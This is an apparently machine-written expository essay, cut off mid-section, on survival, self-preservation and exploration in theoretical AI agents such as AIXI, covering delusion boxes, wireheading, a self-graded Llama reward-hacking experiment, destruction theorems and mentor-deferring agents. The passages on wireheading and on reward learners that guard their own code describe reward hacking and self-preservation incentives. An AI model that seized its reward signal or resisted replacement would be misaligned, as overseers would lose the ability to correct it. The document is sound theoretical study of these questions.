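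The agent has applied probability theory correctly in this reasoning. Imagine 1,000 agents in a risky world and 1,000 in a safe one. After 20 steps, about 122 of the first group and all of the second are alive. Just under 11% of the survivors are therefore in the risky world, and each survivor assigns that same probability to being there. But the 122 are badly mistaken about their own prospects, and they become less cautious the longer they survive. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, since the agent only sees histories in which it has survived.

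Martin and colleagues prove the gain in relative belief for any agent that mixes hypotheses as AIXI does, provided that the hypotheses include both the true environment and its twin. The stronger result, that the estimated risk on the path taken goes to zero, relies on AIXI's particular preference for simple programs. It also describes the limit of infinitely many steps, and with a constant 10% chance of death at each step, fewer than 3 agents in 100,000 would survive even 100 steps.

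An agent that avoids danger doesn't develop the same false confidence. In one of their examples, AIXI can stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal, and it never jumps. Since the true environment and its twin differ only in what happens after a jump, staying put gives AIXI no evidence about which one it is in, and it continues to believe that jumping might kill it. It becomes certain that it will go on living, but not that it is immortal. An agent that has lived a long time may therefore still know about the cliff if it has been careful, or may have concluded that there are no such dangers if it has taken many risks and been lucky.

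### Missing probability as ignorance

These results all depend on interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that it could equally well represent ignorance. When a program in AIXI's mixture stops producing output, it makes no further predictions, but the world may continue. In the example of the green and red lights, the missing 0.1 would then mean that the agent doesn't know what happens in 10% of cases.

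The death reading also fits poorly with AIXI's position outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare this position to that of someone playing a video game. A program could describe the destruction of AIXI's hardware by showing a blank screen forever, without ever ceasing to produce output. Another program could stop producing output for reasons unrelated to danger. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of the paper on ignorance, Wyeth says he does not think the death reading has been "sufficiently justified".

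To give an agent a rule for choosing when it doesn't know what will happen, Wyeth and Hutter consider every complete probability distribution that fits the semimeasure, meaning every way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. These distributions form a credal set. The value of a policy is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set. The formula for calculating this value is called the Choquet integral.

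This changes nothing for the usual agents. If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the worst possible future is an endless series of zeros, which has the same value as the death state. The two readings give different values when 0 is not the lowest possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The weight of reward starts at 1/2 and halves at every step, so always taking action 1 is worth exactly 1.

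On the death reading, taking action 2 forever has a value of 2/3, and the agent plays safe. On the ignorance reading, the value is 4/3, because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst future gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent may get more. The agent therefore takes the risk. A third option, Solomonoff normalisation, drops the programs that have stopped producing output and scales up the rest, which makes action 2 look perfectly safe, with a value of 2.

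| Reading of the missing probability | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1, after subtracting 2 from all rewards | Action 2, after subtracting 2 from all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting 2 from every reward reverses the choice only on the death reading. The worst case moves down with the other rewards, so the shift can't make an agent that plans for the worst start to seek death. In the earlier example, a life worth −0.5 still beats the unknown, which is now worth −1. But this agent isn't always more cautious than one that treats the gap as death. It values the gap below death if some rewards are negative, and above death if all of them are well above 0.

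Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to refute the death reading. They say that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify expecting the worst, and that a well-founded way of normalising might be better. One technical advantage of the worst-case rule is that, under certain conditions, a computer can approximate the resulting values from below. This often fails on the death reading when rewards can be negative. Wyeth's summary describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

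Their generalisation of AIXI to goals other than reward also makes the designer's role clearer. If the missing probability means death, the designer has to assign a value to every history that ends early, and the mathematics allows many choices. Such a history could count as the sum of its rewards, as a total failure, or even as a success if the agent had finished its work.

### The survival agent

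*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines an agent whose goal is survival. The environment can overwrite the agent's code, as in Ring and Orseau's 2012 space-embedded model. The agent receives a utility of 1 at every step where its code is identical to the original and 0 at every other step, and it plans over a fixed number of future steps.

This is a strict idea of survival. If the agent rewrote itself into a cleverer version that was more likely to last, it would score 0 from then on, as though it had died. But if something deleted its code and restored it a step later, the agent would lose only one step of utility.

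Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent explores to some extent, when it expects exploration to be safe, but that in some environments it stops. They describe a world with two actions, where action 1 leaves the agent's code alone and action 0 deletes it for one step. Once the agent considers this world sufficiently probable, it never tries action 0 again. If the world later changed so that action 0 became harmless or even useful, the agent would never find out.

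Suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead and action 0 has always shortened its life by one step. It believes there is a 1% chance that action 0 now opens a shelter that would add 50 steps to its life. On average, trying the action would gain half a step and lose almost a whole one, so the agent doesn't try it. If action 0 does open the shelter, the agent's aim of surviving has led it to a shorter life, even though its choice was correct given its beliefs. An agent that was also curious, and tried action 0 for that reason, would have lived longer.

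### When a reward learner behaves like the survival agent

Ring and Orseau's best-known claim is that an ordinary reward learner can end up behaving just like the survival agent. The argument relies on a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations, including the reward, before the agent receives them. At each step, the agent can include a new program for the box in its action.

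Suppose the agent believes with probability P that it has such a box, and that without using the box it would get an average reward of r. Setting the box to show a reward of 1 forever is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets the full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent replace its reward with about 10¹⁶.

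Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result under three conditions: the manipulating action is available in every state, it always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest actions bring an expected reward of at most some amount below 1. Manipulation is then the better choice at every discount factor. They also trained two small language models on rewards the models assigned themselves. When summarising news articles, Llama-3.1-8B soon gave itself nearly full marks, about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, against about 0.20 for a version that received outside grades. Some of this was overconfidence, since self-grades on the same task still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 when they had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when they determined the reward.

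The experiment supports the first half of Ring and Orseau's argument, that a learner that controls its reward signal may neglect its task. It has no bearing on survival, because nothing in the set-up could destroy the models or take away their control of the grades. Africa and Ting's third condition rules out both by assumption. The condition fails once the environment can overwrite the agent's code, because an agent with its box set to 1 can't gain any more reward from the world but could lose a great deal of it.

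Under three assumptions, Ring and Orseau show that the reward learner acts in the same way as the survival agent, because both get a utility of 1 exactly when their original code is intact. The delusion box guarantees the reward learner full reward as long as it has that code. To ensure that it can't get full reward without the code, they assume that the environment can replace the code with only one alternative, a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to 0. They also assume that information about the outside world still reaches the agent while the box falsifies its reward, so that it can see threats coming, and that both agents already know their environment.

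Ring and Orseau say in their abstract that this happens "under reasonable circumstances", which seems somewhat overstated, because the agent would have no reason to resist replacement code that also left the reward at 1. They present the result as a "statement" with "arguments" rather than a theorem, and they expect, but do not prove, that an agent that has to learn its environment would behave similarly in the long run. Hibbard (2011) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that their arguments about the delusion box are written formally but are not complete proofs.

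Hibbard also offers a way to break the first link. His agent first learns a model of the world, then calculates its utility from the state of that model instead of from its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but judges to be reasonably happy based on what he believes about them. He would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they really were. Setting a box to show happy dogs would not make the dogs in his model any happier. Hibbard demonstrates this with two simple examples but gives no general proof. The agent also needs a description of the dogs that it can match to something in its learned model. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching.

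Ring and Orseau also describe an exception, an agent that seeks knowledge. It gains nothing lasting from the delusion box, because it learns little from observations it has written itself. It still has to protect its code, since the simpleton would learn nothing, and the threat of death makes it more timid. But staying intact earns it no utility until it discovers something, so it cannot be reduced to a survival agent.

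### Whether optimality already contains self-preservation

Someone who thinks a survival clause is unnecessary could cite the results that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death and that the reward learner with a delusion box guards its code. In both, the agent receives 0 after its destruction, which is the lowest possible reward. If staying alive yields negative reward, an equally optimal agent takes the first fatal action it can find. With rewards between −1 and 0, the agent has no reason to prefer the delusion box to death, because the highest reward the box can show is 0, which the agent also receives after death.

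A defender could reply that subtracting 1 from the rewards of life while leaving death at 0 creates a different goal, so the best behaviour changes. This is right, and it explains why the best behaviour stays the same when the death reward is shifted too. But it also means that the self-preservation came from the goal, and optimality only ensured that the agent acted on that goal.

Even with non-negative rewards, an optimal agent may give up its ability to act if the reward for doing so is high enough. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a wiki entry on a thought experiment, describes an agent that is offered an extremely high reward on condition that it can afterwards take only some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. For example, an agent that expects 0.5 per step over the next 100 steps would agree to become a simpleton if it then received 1 per step. If it had misjudged the offer,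 it would lose by accepting, because it could no longer act to raise the low reward. The theorem about certain death doesn't apply, since reward continues to arrive, and Ring and Orseau's equivalence excludes the case by giving the simpleton a reward of 0. Yet the agent can no longer choose what it does, which on many views is enough to count as destruction.

A survival clause would therefore change which agents count as optimal. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers take this idea furthest with a "liveness" score, which rates an action by how likely it makes the agent to survive forever. The score can distinguish between actions only in worlds where the agent has some chance of surviving forever. If the agent faces a constant risk of death at each step, that chance is 0, whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

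Ring and Orseau regard the turn to pure survival as a failure. The reward learner in its delusion box may be excellent at hiding and removing threats, and it would do well on any measure of longevity, but it no longer has any incentive to do the task it was built for. They recommend the knowledge-seeking agent instead, which protects itself so that it can keep learning about the world.

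## Theorems on learning, traps and destruction

An agent that doesn't yet know its environment has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them may be fatal. Nobody can expect such an agent to act optimally from its first step, so theorists may only require it to do well eventually, or limit the total reward it loses through mistakes. These standards differ sharply on an agent that has destroyed itself, which counts as optimal under the first.

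### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of long-run optimality. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after a history h, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, and let V(h) be the value of the agent's own policy from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a set of environments if, in every one of them,

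V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as h gets longer

The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far approach 0. A weakly optimal agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps they take up approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and one that does so with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent could keep pulling the worse lever at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

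Both versions compare the agent with what other policies could earn from its current position. If destruction means a reward of 0 forever, no policy could earn more from there, so a destroyed agent has a gap of 0 and meets the definition. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it had actively led itself into an inescapable "hell". They think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) add in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can achieve weak optimality by heading for traps, because the best policy inside a trap is often simple.

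Even this forgiving standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment, at least for computable discount functions. They start with an environment where pressing "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives nothing. An agent that is becoming optimal there must at some point stop pressing "down" for long stretches. But in another environment, identical up to that point, a long enough stretch of "down" leads to a reward of 1 per press. The agent never discovers this, so it earns at most 1/2 per press forever when it could have earned almost twice as much.

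This argument need not apply to an agent that explores at random, because nobody can predict when its last long exploration will be. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe such an agent, Inq. It is strongly optimal in every computable environment, provided that its horizon doesn't keep growing as it ages.

### What a trap costs in regret

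Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than it would have if it had known the environment and followed the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average shortfall per step approaches 0. According to Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, theorists call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm can guarantee this. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret counts the reward lost by falling into a trap, because the best policy never fell into it.

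A two-door example shows how much regret a trap can cause. An agent must open one of two unmarked doors. One is fatal, and the other leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. If the agent opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret per step is p when the left door is fatal and 1 − p when the right one is. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Every learner, however intelligent, therefore has an expected regret of at least 500 over 1,000 steps in at least one of the two worlds. Yet every agent that opens a door is asymptotically optimal, because a surviving agent earns 1 per step and no policy could earn a dead agent more than 0.

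The learner with the lowest worst-case regret tosses a coin. Suppose it could also stay in the corridor and receive a reward of 0.3 per step. Staying would give it a regret of 0.7 in both worlds, which is worse than the coin toss, so it would still open a door and die half the time. It would stay only if the reward in the corridor were more than 0.5 per step. A low-regret agent therefore avoids death only to the extent that dying reduces its reward, just like the agent that knew the odds in the risky job.

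Leike and colleagues prove that one learning method's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, but only by assuming recoverability, which roughly means that the agent can always make up for its mistakes. They call this assumption unavoidable, and the example of the two doors shows why. A similar condition appears in results about finite environments, where the least regret any learner can guarantee depends on the environment's diameter. The diameter is roughly the time needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, so a single trap makes it infinite.

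One could object that regret sets an unfair benchmark, because nobody at the doors could know which one to open. A commenter on the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* suggests comparing a learner with the best of some class of algorithms that excludes "just pick the absolute best answer", but adds that any natural class includes algorithms that pick the best answer by luck. For example, "always open the left door" is a very short program, and it is the best one in half of the cases.

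### An agent that tries everything

Asymptotic optimality doesn't require an agent to survive, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in many environments it is incompatible with survival. If an agent's design guarantees asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, then with probability 1 the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction.

The theorem relies on the No Heaven assumption about the environment the agent is really in. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the assumption is that no course of action has a value approaching 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it doesn't get nearly maximal rewards for almost the whole of its horizon. (The room behind the good door breaks this assumption, since an agent there has nothing left to look for.)

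The main step is a lemma called Try Everything. It holds that if a situation the agent can recognise keeps coming up, a strongly optimal agent will follow, infinitely many times, every course of action that a computer could carry out from that situation.

To see why, suppose that an agent often stands on a certain wall, jumps off it five times, and never jumps again. Suppose also that a second environment is identical except that the sixth jump brings a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes a sixth jump, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the agent stands on the wall, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's own value below 1, and the gap never closes. The agent therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee that it is optimal in all environments.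 The same reasoning rules out stopping after any other number of jumps, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to multi-step courses of action.

It makes no difference how implausible the second environment is. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out all his life. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment would have to find out.

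To complete the proof, suppose that a course of action, started from some recurring situation, destroys the agent with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent will follow this course again and again. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. With ε = 1%, the chance is about 37% after 100 attempts, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if the dangerous opportunity stops recurring. The version for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it applies only to situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

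The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent can survive. An agent might space out its experiments so widely that the hundredth comes after a billion steps. The result is therefore a poor guide to the risk over a practical period. Still, the known asymptotically optimal agents offer little reassurance, because Cohen and colleagues note that all three that they review try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

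In Thompson sampling, the method that Leike and colleagues studied, the agent picks an environment at random, with a probability equal to its current belief in that environment. It acts as though that environment were the real one for about the length of its horizon, then picks again. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to a world where stepping off a cliff is the best thing to do, and only stepping off could change that probability. It then has a 1% chance of stepping off in each period, and a 63% chance of doing so within the first hundred periods. Another of the three methods, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn enough. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions which, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

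### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem covers every event, though destruction is the one that most worries Cohen and colleagues. For example, an agent that keeps having a chance to find a buried treasure will eventually either find it or lose the chance. Because the theorem is this general, Cohen and colleagues could leave "destroyed" undefined. For readers who want an exact definition, they suggest imagining a particular person at a computer terminal who reads the agent's history and is asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. The event is then the set of histories for which that person would answer yes with a probability above 0.9.

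Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when destruction has become inaccessible to it. An event is accessible if the agent could bring it about with some fixed probability, however small, from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring. They agree that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before self-destruction became impossible. They mention that staff in mental hospitals know that even a pen gives people the means.

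The word seems too strong for some of the cases it covers. An agent might keep adding backups, so that its best attempt to destroy itself would succeed with probability 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. Destruction never becomes impossible, but its probability eventually falls below any fixed level and stays there, so it counts as inaccessible. Most people would call this agent robust. The theorem doesn't rule out this outcome, but it doesn't establish how likely an agent is to reach it while trying everything along the way.

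The theorem limits any definition of optimality that requires both long-run learning and survival. Under the No Heaven assumption, an agent can meet such a definition only if its own destruction becomes inaccessible at some point.

### Caution that depends on the prior

Bayes-optimality seems a natural alternative to asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent uses its own beliefs to weigh an experiment's possible gains against its possible losses, so it can ignore the sixth jump if it considers heaven unlikely enough. AIXI is Bayes-optimal but not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem.

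They illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 either never pays, or pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never paying and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, ..., so i = 0 gets 1/4. Its discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it receives 1 and can continue to receive 1 forever. Otherwise, it loses the reward for that step and goes back to action 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

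0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so exploring is better than never exploring. Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and its belief that action 1 never pays rises to at least 102/103, or 99%. Another try is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, and the same limit applies however long the agent waits before trying again. A Bayes-optimal agent would stop there. If action 1 in fact started to pay at step 1,000, the agent would earn half of what it could have earned for the rest of its existence.

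The agent can't die in this example, and it gives up only because further tries would lose too much reward. Adding a risk of death would make it more cautious but wouldn't necessarily stop it from trying. The try at step 0 would still be worthwhile with up to about a 15% chance of immediate death, because 0.85 × 0.5875 is very nearly 0.5.

How cautious the agent is depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs before it has observed anything. Leike and Hutter give an extreme example. For any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "do nothing", they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then define a prior that puts nearly all its weight on this environment and a little on AIXI's usual mixture. They call it a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent stick to an arbitrary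 policy to avoid losing all future reward.

While the agent follows the policy, the threatening environment gives the same observations as the usual mixture, so the agent never gains any evidence against the threat. If the weights make the agent 99% sure of the threat, it values any deviation at less than 0.01 and keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. Even a bad policy will usually meet this condition. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent has to predict a sequence of bits and follows a policy that gets every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half of them right. Oddly, an agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem in the same task, because hell lies further in the future.

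The same construction works for reckless policies. One prior makes doing nothing nearly optimal, and another does the same for walking off every cliff. Leike and Hutter also prove that some priors make every policy exactly optimal for an agent with a limited lifetime. Bayes-optimality therefore doesn't guarantee survival, or even effort, without further assumptions about the prior.

Leike and Hutter agree that these priors come from unnatural reference machines, so a supporter of AIXI could call them contrived, but they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Some of the bad machines are also fairly close to ordinary ones. Any program written for the ordinary machine needs only ten extra bits to run on a dogmatic machine that makes deviation worth less than 0.001. Translating in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary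 machine and the favoured policy, and "do nothing" has a short description.

These results also affect universal intelligence, which weights environments in the same way. Leike and Hutter leave AIXI unchanged and find the first action it would choose. They then construct an environment where that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven, and give that environment almost all the weight. Under this weighting, AIXI scores close to 0 and the best agents score close to 1.

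Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, so this comparison, which needs no weights, cannot rank agents. Wherever two policies first differ, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever for following the first policy and 0 forever for following the second, and another does the reverse. If universal intelligence is the measure, whether a cautious agent is more intelligent than one that walks off cliffs therefore always depends on the weights given to environments.

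### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In the forum discussion, someone asked why Cohen and colleagues recommend more theory about "parenting" artificial agents rather than just Bayes-optimality. One author replied that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that it strikes the right balance. The author thinks that exploration isn't safe, and that an agent should have a person or some other trusted party do it instead.

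Their agent, Mentee, works on this principle. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best according to its beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The mentor could be a person and needn't be an expert at earning reward. Mentee learns about both the environment and the mentor's habits. To set its probability of deferring, it estimates the expected information per step from following the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. It multiplies each estimate by a constant, caps each result at 1 and uses a weighted average of the results as the probability.

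Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0 and that, in the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. Both results assume that Mentee's horizon doesn't keep growing and that its initial beliefs don't rule out the real environment or the mentor's real policy. The probability of deferring goes to 0 because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn, and it would learn an infinite amount if it kept deferring at a steady rate. If its value were consistently lower than the mentor's, Mentee would detect this, because by then it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor. Mentee may also do better than the mentor, which an agent that only imitated the mentor could not.

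The guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with what the mentor would achieve from Mentee's current position, so it can still hold after Mentee falls into a trap, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee might still destroy itself while doing what it believes to be best. If Mentee is at the two doors, believes the left one has a 60% chance of being safe, and has a 90% chance of deferring, it opens the left door itself in the other 10% of cases. By its own estimate, 40% of those end in death, for a total risk of 4%.

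Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

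This is a fair demonstration that the method can work, though the conditions favoured it. The mentor knew the traps perfectly, while Mentee's rivals had to find them by themselves. Cohen and colleagues also didn't compare Mentee with a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the mentor and how much from not having to try everything.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 work on delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee in a simpler setting. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite however long it runs. This regret is measured against the best policy from the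 start, so a fatal mistake would count in full. At the two doors, such an agent would have to let the mentor choose. If the mentor knew which door was safe, which the agent could not have learned safely by experiment, the regret would be 0 instead of 1/2.

Kosoy's rule requires the agent to meet the same state more than once. In the general environments that Cohen and colleagues consider, the whole history may matter, and no history repeats. In a more practical version, the agent asks for help whenever the current state doesn't resemble any familiar one, and their review lists several such methods. These methods depend on how the agent measures resemblance, since a fatal door may look just like a safe one.

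Alternatively, the agent could act while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than their own method if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. They worry about long, unfamiliar sequences of actions that a mentor would never think of taking and wouldn't recognise as dangerous.

### How much an agent already knows

Commenters in the forum discussion doubted that the theorem on destruction is very relevant to real agents. One pointed out that it concerns agents that must do well in any possible universe, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, so they can act well without exploring everything. The author replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction, and compared the cautious option to slowing science in some dangerous areas.

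The commenter is right about the theorem, whose proof needs the environment where the sixth jump leads to heaven. Designers don't have to build an agent with a guarantee for every computable world, and if they exclude such environments, the agent no longer has to jump. But the author has a point about uncertainty in general, because prior knowledge protects an agent only if it covers the danger the agent meets. In the two-door example, which doesn't depend on strange universes, the agent knows everything except which door is fatal, and it still can't keep its regret below 1/2.

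Some exploration is safe because the agent already has a model that it can trust. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant doesn't know whether they will like it, but is quite sure that it won't kill them. An agent could likewise look for actions whose results are uncertain but from which it is confident it can recover. Cohen and colleagues' review includes methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return to its current state. In the example of the two doors, an agent using such a method would stay in the corridor and survive, but it would earn 0.3 per step when it might have earned 1.

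This approach depends on an accurate model. Martin and colleagues' result about survivors shows that an agent that learned its model through a series of lucky escapes may be far too confident. Children have a similar problem. One commenter remarked that toddlers would investigate electrical sockets and moving vehicles if nobody stopped them. Cohen and colleagues note that until a child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate, parents keep the child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck isn't.

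Parents and other mentors get some of their knowledge from other people's mistakes. People know which mushrooms are poisonous partly because others ate them, and learning this way works as long as each mistake kills only a few people. A mentor is much less help with a danger that nobody has met before, or one that would leave no survivors to report it.

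## Models of ruin and survival from economics and biology

The learner at the two doors may die because it doesn't know which one is fatal. Economists and biologists have also studied agents that know the odds exactly but can still be ruined, and have asked whether the agents that maximise are the ones that survive.

A gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on heads in every round maximises expected wealth, which after ten rounds is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times the starting amount. But a single loss takes everything, so the gambler has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of finishing with 1,024 times the starting amount and a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing.

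### Growth, ruin and the Kelly rule

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a different aim for repeated bets in 1956, which was to maximise the expected growth rate of wealth. If the gambler always stakes a fraction f of current wealth, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The growth rate per round is therefore

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2% a round in the long run.

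| Stake in each round | Expected wealth after 10 rounds | Median wealth after 10 rounds | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | total loss |

At a stake of 40%, expected wealth rises by 8% a round, yet almost everyone who plays for long enough loses nearly everything.

Kelly's rule maximises growth, which isn't the same as maximising survival. It never takes wealth to zero, as long as money can be divided without limit, but many agents fail well before zero. Suppose the gambler has to stop for good if wealth ever falls to half the starting amount or less. The Kelly gambler then has between a 40% and 50% chance of having to stop, while a gambler who stakes 10% has a chance of about a tenth, and one who never bets has none.

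In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big Though Years to Act Are Long* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson objected that long-run growth isn't everyone's goal. He accepted that a Kelly gambler who plays for long enough will almost certainly end up ahead of a rival who stakes a different fixed fraction of their wealth. But a gambler who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything, because the tiny chance of an enormous win makes up for all the losses. A cautious gambler, whose satisfaction with wealth W is −1/W, should stake about 10% in every round, no matter how many there are. Kelly's stake is best only for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth.

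The physicist Ole Peters reopened the argument in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). In physics, a quantity is ergodic if its average over time in one system equals its average across many parallel copies. (Ergodic environments in reinforcement learning are a related idea.) The wealth of the gambler who stakes everything is not ergodic, since the average across parallel gamblers grows by 20% a round while nearly all of them go broke. Peters argues that people should care about growth over time because each person lives through only one sequence of events, and that this explains much caution without any special taste for safety. Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that he had misdescribed expected utility theory, which doesn't depend on ergodicity.

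Peters has a good point about gamblers who reinvest everything and play for a long time. But he doesn't seem to have answered Samuelson, because the arithmetic doesn't show that a gambler should care about the long run. For example, someone who needs six times their money by tomorrow, and has no use for less, would be right to bet boldly.

### Firms that maximise profit and fail

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition leaves only firms that act as if they were maximising expected profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that firms survive by making positive profits, whether or not those are the largest possible, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which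 road that is can predict where people will still be travelling later, although no traveller planned anything.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested Friedman's argument in a model of a firm whose earnings vary randomly around a positive average. The firm starts with some capital and fails if that capital reaches zero. The owner decides when to withdraw money for the investors and may also choose between safer and riskier projects. Dutta and Radner assume that every project carries some risk and that extra capital brings diminishing returns.

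They define profit as the expected total of withdrawals, discounted at the market interest rate. They count withdrawals rather than earnings because an owner who maximised discounted earnings would never pay the investors anything, since every withdrawal brings failure closer.

An owner who maximises profit withdraws nothing while the firm's capital is below a certain level, called the barrier, and pays out everything above it, because another dollar kept in the firm beyond that level would add less than a dollar to its value. The firm's capital therefore never rises above the barrier, and with probability 1 the firm eventually suffers a run of losses long enough to destroy it.

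Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. It starts with $20 million, the interest rate is 5%, and the owner controls only the withdrawals. The best barrier is then about $36 million, and the withdrawals are worth about $183 million. If the owner instead paid out a steady $5 million a year, they would be worth only about $89 million, but the firm's chance of never failing would be

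1 − exp(−2 × (10 − 5) × 20/100) ≈ 86%

The profit-maximising firm is certain to fail eventually, but in this example failure takes about 600 years on average. If the standard deviation were $30 million, it would take about 21 years, so the theorem matters much more for volatile businesses.

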